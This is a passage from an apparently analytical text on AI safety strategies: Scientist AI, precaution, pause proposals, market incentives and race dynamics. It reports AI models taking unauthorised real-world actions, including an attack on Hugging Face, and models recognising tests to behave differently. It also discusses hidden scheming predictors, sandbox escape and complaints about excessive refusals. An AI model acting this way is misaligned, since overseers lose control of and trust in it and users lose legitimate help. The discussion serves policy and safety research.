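Some developers hope to build systems that never acquire dangerous properties. A modest version of this approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. At the Seoul meeting, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, described an experiment called *Deep Ignorance*. Removing material about bioweapons from the training data made models far weaker on a test of dangerous biology. Teaching them this knowledge afterwards took more than ten times as much effort as undoing any other method. Biderman thinks this works only for self-contained subjects that most users don't need, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

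Yoshua Bengio has a more radical proposal, called Scientist AI. LawZero, the non-profit organisation he founded, is developing this system to predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. The proposal's central assumption is that intelligence can exist without agency, the pursuit of goals. LawZero's Iulian Serban acknowledged in Seoul that this is unproven.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the system in three stages:

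1. Software labels the training data by source. If the Flat Earth Society claims something, the system records only that the society claimed it. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements count as facts.
2. Developers train a Predictor to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given those data. An Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too.
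3. A guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer.

The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of the harm. It withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more. For example, an answer that raised the probability from 1% to 2% would raise the log-odds by about 0.7.

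The labels are supposed to stop the Predictor from imitating people. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as its writers would, and may pick up their drives in the process. The Predictor instead has to explain why somebody wrote the text, and one possible explanation is that the text is true.

Bengio and colleagues call the other safeguard consequence-invariance. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, but they may never reward it, or choose one version of it over another, because of those effects. Preference training breaks this rule because it rewards answers for pleasing people.

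### The safety theorem

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To limit this risk, Bengio and colleagues consider all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce and sort them into bands with similar training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

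If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, so the value of the result depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are actually small.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, a total of 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

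The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration. The calculation is still misleadingly reassuring, because the share could be as high as 1% if one blind spot, such as failing to recognise flattery as manipulation, caused all 10,000 mistakes.

The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards harm, so it does not favor the dangerous Predictors. The lack of reward matters more than their rarity, because random networks that can translate French are also extremely rare, yet training finds them by rewarding translation. A dangerous tendency could therefore become common if it accompanied something that improves predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing Predictors with equal error and checking whether any information available to the training process distinguishes the dangerous ones.

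They also suggest that testers search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but a search that finds none wouldn't confirm it. Scientist AI therefore still needs testing, and a test that finds no danger is no easier to interpret than it is for existing models.

### Objections to Scientist AI

One objection is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that each training run uses a fixed set of data, so the Predictor is not rewarded for influencing the world. The results of its answers may enter the data for a later run, but only as ordinary observations. This is a good reply as long as developers stick to this procedure. Companies normally keep whichever version their customers like best, and doing so here would again select for the consequences of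 the system's answers.

Some predictions affect whether they come true. If a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a forecast that the bank will survive may also come true. The Predictor can model both outcomes, and the software around it selects which forecast to give, using explicit rules that people can audit but still have to write.

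The Predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its reasons in words, and that training penalises reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent. They concede that beliefs which can't be put into words could remain hidden, but argue that a hidden schemer would still have to make the coordinated mistakes that the theorem covers. This argument therefore depends on the same two unmeasured numbers.

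Small risks can also add up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, which is below the guardrail's limit. If the effects accumulate, 100 such answers multiply the odds by about 148, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore must separately assume that a perfectly honest Predictor, behind its guardrail, would keep the total risk acceptable.

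The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the agents that people might build on top of the Predictor. The last omission is serious because customers want AI that carries out tasks. The work is also still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. They also intend to train the Predictor from scratch, which could make it expensive to match the abilities of its rivals. Scientist AI identifies a real source of danger in present training methods, but its safety is still a research hypothesis.

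### Defence before danger

These agendas take time, and meanwhile other people are making AI more powerful. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to speed up technologies that reduce catastrophic risks and slow down those that increase them. The principle concerns the order in which inventions arrive, so it can apply even to inventions that would be developed eventually. A vaccine, for example, is more useful before an outbreak than after it.

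In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It puts more weight on building defences, such as better vaccines and more secure software, and on avoiding defences that concentrate power. Berger and Oehlsen quote Buterin's view that "maximize profit" won't automatically lead the world to the right technologies. They think companies underinvest in AI safety because its benefits go to everyone, while a company that slows down bears the cost alone.

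Both proposals need a way to tell defensive technologies from dangerous ones. This is fairly easy for an air filter but hard for an AI that finds software flaws, because defenders can patch the flaws it finds and criminals can exploit them. When both sides can use the same technology, developers can still control who gets it first.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This gave the selected organisations a head start of about two months.

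How much defenders gained from early access is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, so the evidence for restricting the model is stronger than the evidence that early access helped.

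A head start also helps only those who receive it and have time to install the patches. Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects with few staff, and Anthropic has since launched an opt-in service that looks for flaws in such projects. By October, criminals could download open models that were skilled at hacking, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so defenders can't count on keeping an advantage for long.

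### Priorities from Singapore

In April 2025, researchers from the United States, China and other countries met in Singapore to agree on what the field should study. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the work into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure what AI systems can do and how much harm they might cause, including better methods of measurement.
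- Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, design it accordingly and verify the result.
- Control covers ways to monitor systems after release and intervene when they misbehave.

Testing belongs mainly to risk assessment, while proof and Scientist AI belong to development. Interpretability is useful in all three areas. The report recommends defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure need not lead to disaster. This is sensible because every agenda has a serious weakness, but the layers must fail for different reasons. If a test, a probe and a monitor all depend on the model not recognising them, they would provide much less protection than three independent layers.

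The *Singapore Consensus* doesn't say how to divide a budget among the three areas, and the researchers would probably have disagreed about that. It does identify work that rivals have reason to share. Aircraft manufacturers compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. AI companies and governments could similarly share methods for measuring risk or detecting a loss of control without revealing how to build a stronger model.

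## The precautionary approach

No research agenda can yet show that an AI much stronger than today's would be safe, but companies keep building stronger models. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting in such situations. Under all of them, lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. The rules differ on who must prove what, which can determine whether a company may release a model at all.

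### Two rules with one name

The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not specify which measures they should take.

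The strong form reverses the burden of proof. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others met in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), holds that whoever proposes an activity "should bear the burden of proof". The statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it doesn't require precautions to be cost-effective.

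Suppose a company wants to release an open-weight model that knows a lot of biology. Testers have tried 3,000 times to get dangerous instructions out of it and never succeeded, but experts disagree about whether a determined user could. Under the weak form, the government can't treat that disagreement as a reason to do nothing. It might make the company pay for more tests and report incidents, but the release could go ahead. Under the strong form, the company has to prove that the model is safe. It can't, so the release would stop. Even 3,000 independent attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate of almost 1 in 1,000, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

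The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong form. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the weak versions "unobjectionable and important" and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls.

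Advocates sometimes defend the weak form and then ask for the strong one. An early Gulf Times article on AI, by the policy researcher Maciej Kuziemski, starts from the Rio principle but then recommends shifting the burden of responsibility to the creators of algorithms. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, quotes a reading under which precautionary regulation can be justified "until the risk is disproved", which is a much greater demand than the Rio principle makes.

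The strong form can work in practice. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, gives the example of new medicines, which a company must test extensively before American regulators will approve them. The company can meet this burden because it tests a particular drug for a particular disease. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses to test, so AEI prefers rules for specific applications. Such rules would suit a model that reads chest scans, but would not help if a model were dangerous before anyone had applied it to a particular task.

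### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend the strong form for a narrow class of dangers. They call these dangers "ruin", meaning a loss that allows no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and can't place another bet. Their main target was genetically modified crops, but people who fear superintelligence reason in much the same way. The argument has five premises:

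1. The harm would be total and irreversible.
2. It could spread through the whole system instead of staying local.
3. A loss that lasts for ever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.
4. Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them.
5. Evidence of ruin arrives only when it is too late to use.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody should take such a risk without near-certainty that the action is safe.

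Human extinction is irreversible by definition, but most AI disasters would fall short of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe, *C*, from the chance that it leads to a permanent end, *E*. In full,

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and one catastrophe in 20 is permanent, the first term is only 0.5%. The last term covers a permanent loss without that catastrophe, such as people gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back. The paper argues that a claim of permanence needs its own argument, explaining why realistic ways to recover would remain unavailable. After a cyberattack that shut down power grids for a month, the survivors could rebuild. A hostile superintelligence might prevent them from rebuilding, so the ruin argument applies to that danger and not to most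 others.

AI fits the premise about spreading better than crops do. People can copy a model around the world in hours, and every copy has the same faults, though a widespread fault can still be minor.

The premise about infinite harm is the weakest. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. A permanent benefit measured the same way would also be infinite, and some people hope superintelligence would bring one. If humanity would eventually die out anyway, the loss is enormous but finite, and its probability matters again.

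Refusing to build AI might also leave people exposed to other kinds of ruin, such as an engineered pandemic that better medical technology could have stopped. Taleb and colleagues reply that adding a technology to fight a threat tends to create new dangers, and that removing the threat's cause is often wiser. They add that natural risks of ruin must be tiny, because life has survived three billion years of natural variation. This is a fair answer about asteroids, but we have no such record of surviving engineered pandemics, and nobody can remove the knowledge that makes them possible.

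The way small risks add up is simple arithmetic. If each exposure carries a probability of ruin *p*, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin adds up to about 1% after 100 exposures and 63% after 10,000. If every new generation of frontier models carries the same risk, ruin eventually becomes nearly certain. But the risk might fall. If the first generation carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%. A developer could therefore answer this argument by showing that the risk is falling fast enough.

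Nobody can learn from extinction, but people may be able to learn from smaller failures that come first, such as Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations. Taleb and colleagues compare taking reassurance from past survival to playing Russian roulette and calling it safe because the gun didn't go off. They are right that past survival may be luck, but investigators who reproduce a failure learn something about its cause, unlike a player who survives a round.

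Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubt about forecasts is a reason for more caution. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and ruin occurs if an outcome falls three or more units below the average. With a standard deviation of one unit, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 740. With a standard deviation of two, it is about 1 in 15, although the average hasn't changed. The argument holds if doubt widens the range of outcomes. Doubt that AI could ever overpower humanity is different, because it lowers the estimated chance of the worst outcomes.

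The argument's record is also a reason for caution in applying it. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops "squarely" under the principle but exempted small amounts of nuclear power. In a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein observes that crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples for this kind of reasoning. Taleb and colleagues could answer that a few decades without harm prove little, since they think only a very long history without harm counts as evidence. But by that standard, almost no new technology that affects the whole world could meet the burden of proof.

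### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form is that it "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids both acting and not acting when either could cause harm. A regulator who holds back a new drug until its maker proves it safe protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water could drive people to private wells that contain more of it. Even spending on safety might lead to deaths by making people poorer. By one disputed estimate that Sunstein uses, a $200 million regulation could cause as many as 30 deaths.

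The objection applies to AI. If a health ministry bans a cancer-screening system until its maker proves it safe, some women may die of cancers the system would have found, but others may die of cancers it misses if the ministry allows it. Bostrom makes the same objection when he calculates the lives lost while waiting for superintelligence.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone gains, and they fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones. The Wingspread statement asks decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action", but it puts the burden of proof only on the person who wants to act.

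Critics of the precautionary principle say that anyone who followed it would never cross the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that the principle applies only to risks of ruin. One pedestrian's death doesn't kill everyone else, and other people may learn from it. Progress has always come through mistakes with limited consequences, and the principle doesn't apply to those. On this reading, the health ministry should weigh the screening system's costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

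Sunstein also accepts a restricted version. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that precautions against the worst case make sense when outcomes could be catastrophic. *‘We simply do not know’* examines a version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who imagines two options. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B is the sensible choice. The rule behind this choice is called maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner would use it only when four things are true:

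- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities.
- The worst outcome is unacceptable.
- People care little about the gains they would give up.
- The threat is realistic.

The main dispute is whether AI meets the condition about gains. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi whose driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. Bostrom compares AI to surgery for a fatal disease, which would justify a much higher risk. The two comparisons differ mostly in how much there is to gain from taking the risk.

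Supporters of a ban on superintelligence say that narrower tools can provide most of AI's benefits. If so, people would give up little under a ban, and Gardiner's rule would apply. The screening programmes in Sweden and India show that narrow tools can do a lot of good, but nobody knows whether such tools could cure ageing, the gain Bostrom cares about most. Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would sacrifice extraordinary gains. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

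### A probability nobody knows

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, object that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI well enough to base policy on the estimate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so on this view a researcher's estimate of 10% is a guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

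This is a good objection to treating such numbers as data, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for choosing. A government that ignores the danger is also relying on a guess. But not knowing the probability is no reason to assume it's high, so Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic. Otherwise anyone could demand precautions by inventing a disaster.

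Governments can sometimes act without knowing the probability. Break-even analysis, which Sunstein recommends when people can at least put limits on a risk, asks how likely a harm would have to be for a precaution to be worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. It is worth the money if that chance is above

10 billion / (0.5 × 10 trillion) = 0.2%.

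People who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 20% can still agree to buy a cheap safeguard. A halt to development that gave the same protection against a $10 trillion loss but cost $2 trillion would be justified only if the risk were above 40%. The threshold would be lower for preventing extinction, which would be far worse, but disagreement about probabilities matters much more for a halt than for the safeguard.

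### Three calls to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the pause to write safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

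Requiring AI to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" is the strong form of the precautionary approach, borrowed from criminal law. But the letter's footnote supports it with a weaker principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A car meets the weaker standard without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter's six-month pause was also very little time to meet the higher standard. More than three years later, METR found Anthropic's case against misalignment far from adequate.

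The leading developers carried on, and models far more powerful than GPT-4 followed without a global catastrophe. So the step the letter opposed was survivable. This is much weaker evidence that superintelligence would be survivable, because it could have abilities that none of those models had.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. If so, an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits is enough to rule out building it, and they don't really need the precautionary principle. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, make the precautionary argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions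 against risks hundreds of times less likely.

A proposed treaty led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and have inspectors monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If that rate held for five years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 operations using less than a 240th of the computing.

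Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. A permanent dictatorship might be irreversible too, so Sunstein's objection applies even when the principle covers only catastrophes. They reply that the present course is worse, because ten people or fewer might control the first obedient superintelligence. They may be right, but they are now comparing two risks rather than applying a rule that forbids one of them. Sunstein predicted that any workable version of the principle would end up comparing risks in this way.

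The most widely supported proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025 and which more than 134,000 people have signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

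The institute released an American poll with it, in which 64% said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result. Only 5% supported the present unregulated development, but many of the others may want rules without wanting a prohibition.

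The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Who is right depends on whether anyone could ever produce the evidence needed to lift the prohibition.

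### What could produce a consensus

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, says that scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". No useful system could meet that standard if it is taken literally, since even an AI that reads medical scans can harm a patient by missing a tumour. A more achievable standard is that people can reliably keep control of the system. Passing tests wouldn't establish this, because a superintelligence might recognise the tests and behave differently. A proof that it can't leave its sandbox would help, but only if the proof's assumptions about hardware and people were right.

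Scher and colleagues would instead consider lifting their halt after alignment researchers had built a track record of solving problems over years and had agreed on which methods work. Before each new model is trained, researchers could publish predictions of how it will misbehave, then check them after training. Blind audits of models with planted faults could add to the record. Repeated success, especially against sceptics trying to make the methods fail, would be better evidence than any single test.

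The treaty would confine this work to fairly weak models. Yudkowsky and Soares think success with weak models may not carry over to much stronger systems, and a scientist who agrees would not be convinced by a record of such success. Raising the limit in small steps would provide evidence from stronger systems. But each step has to be small enough that a failure is survivable, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

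The statement also doesn't define "broad". In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Many of them would have to change their minds for a consensus to be broad. A government could repeat the survey each year and set a threshold for lifting the prohibition, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply to the answers. If the estimates fell without new experimental results to explain the change, the researchers would only be agreeing on a different guess.

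## The commercial approach

If scientists can't agree on how dangerous AI is, governments could leave the question to buyers and sellers, and no official would have to estimate the probability of a disaster. On a purely commercial view, safety is worth what it earns or saves the company. A company that sells an AI bookkeeper, for example, keeps spending on accuracy until an extra dollar no longer brings back more than a dollar through higher sales, cheaper insurance, fewer lawsuits or a better share price.

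Few people defend this view in its pure form, and it is easy to confuse with accelerationism. Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as possible because they think speed itself does the most good. People who trust the market have no fixed opinion about speed. If banks won't buy an AI agent until it stops paying forged invoices, people who trust the market will accept the delay, which accelerationists would count as a loss. The two groups would also disagree about a government subsidy for a faster model that nobody wanted to buy.

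### Why companies pay for safety

Customers give companies the most direct reason to make AI safer. A firm that uses AI to pay invoices loses money whenever the AI makes a mistake, so it will pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes.

Liability also gives companies a financial reason to protect people who aren't their customers. Suppose a flaw in a delivery robot has a 10% chance of causing $50 million in injuries, and repairing it would cost $2 million. If the courts make the company pay for injuries, it can expect to lose $5 million by leaving the flaw alone, so it repairs the robot. Insurers can strengthen the effect by charging careless companies more. They also have a reason to find out which companies are careless, and American insurers already fund the institute that compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers.

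Reputation is the third reason, and Anthropic has relied on it more than any other AI company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, stressed its "safety-first" culture when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading, so a reputation for caution is at least compatible with commercial success. The reputation may not have caused that success, because Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models.

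### What customers asked for in 2026

Customers have been less enthusiastic about safeguards that protect other people. In September, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models to answer complaints about the previous ones. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) lists cost, data sharing and excessive refusals among those complaints. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it. Some of those complaints are fair, but a biologist who gets a refusal can't see any attack that the safeguard prevented.

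The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused, on safety grounds, to give way over military uses. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but its deal gave the department a replacement supplier.

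Reputation also encourages safety only if it reflects how a company behaves, and most customers can't inspect a model to check. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic's reputation was always a "veneer of safety". Khlaaf says the company has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Outside auditors might help buyers judge whether a company is as careful as its advertising suggests.

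### Losses too large for any company

The commercial approach has a more serious problem with preventing catastrophes. Prevention is a public good, and companies usually supply too little of it because everyone benefits whether or not they pay.

Liability could in principle correct this, but a court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion, to society. The company can lose only $1 trillion, so the safeguard is worth only $5 billion to its shareholders. If it costs $20 billion, they will reject it, even though society would gain $30 billion.

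Compulsory insurance would fill the gap only if insurers offered enough cover. When American utilities were planning the first commercial nuclear plants in the 1950s, private insurers offered about $60 million of cover per plant, much less than a serious accident might cost. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total, leaving the public with the rest of the risk.

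Courts could instead charge companies extra for smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay something for the large risk while they still had the money. But the court would have to estimate how much worse the accident could have been, which brings back the measurement problem the market was supposed to avoid.

None of these methods works for extinction, because no court, insurer or claimant would be left afterwards. Share prices don't help either. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they bought the shares anyway. This was not necessarily foolish, because an investor would die in the catastrophe with or without the shares, so the risk gives them little reason to pay less.

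### A race between two companies

Competition creates a further problem, because a company that delays for safety may lose the market to one that doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of a race to develop the first powerful AI:

- Each company has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each company chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
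- Precautions slow a company down, so the one with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other company. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity, *e*, is 0 when a company doesn't mind who wins and 1 when it considers losing as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with dropping precautions. When *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution helps a company as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

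Take two companies with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one of them cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8, so the cut gains it 0.008. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. The cut therefore pays, and the other company can do the same sum. They stop cutting at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. For *n* companies, the stopping point is

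*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

Each company has a 50% chance of winning this race, and the winner has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, so the race is worth 0.25 to each. If both companies had kept to complete safety, it would have been worth 0.5 to each. Both would gain from a rule that bound them equally, but neither can get that result by following the rule alone.

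The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each company knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five companies, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two companies, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five companies, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals make every version in the table more dangerous. The reason is clearest when all capabilities are public. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would do better to drop some precautions and overtake. The average lead shrinks from a third with two companies to a sixth with five, so the leader's safety level falls too.

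Information about capabilities also increases the risk. Companies that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities all choose the same moderate level, but a company that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. With two companies and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from zero when they know nothing to 42% when they have full knowledge. This result applies to information such as a public ranking of models, so it is not an argument against publishing safety test results.

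Extra competitors can lower the risk. If *µ* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each company knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two companies and 1.3% with five. Only weak companies take risks under those conditions, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas several AI companies now share a market in which second place pays very well. That should keep enmity between commercial rivals well below 1. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a company down, which is wrong for precautions that customers want. However, it understates the risk by counting only the winner's precautions. Fortune (2026) reports that models Anthropic and OpenAI were still testing have already taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including an attack on the AI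 company Hugging Face.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, consisting largely of if-then commitments, or promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of ability. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause without them. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with one that no longer promises a pause. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

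The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the same reason at more length. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The companies in the race model reason in much the same way. But Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem.

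Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. It said it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for a single company. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security against theft by foreign states as "currently not possible".

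In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They point out that a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old pledge even gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would have been very expensive. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a list of public but non-binding goals.

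Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. This is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but it doesn't strengthen the case for relying on the market, because the company withdrew the promise that could have cost it the most. They also worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Companies don't always yield to commercial pressure. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it might pose critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said its most capable models required no pause if it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. About two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The race model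 would not have predicted any delay, though a few weeks is a small sacrifice.

### "Not a safe AI company"

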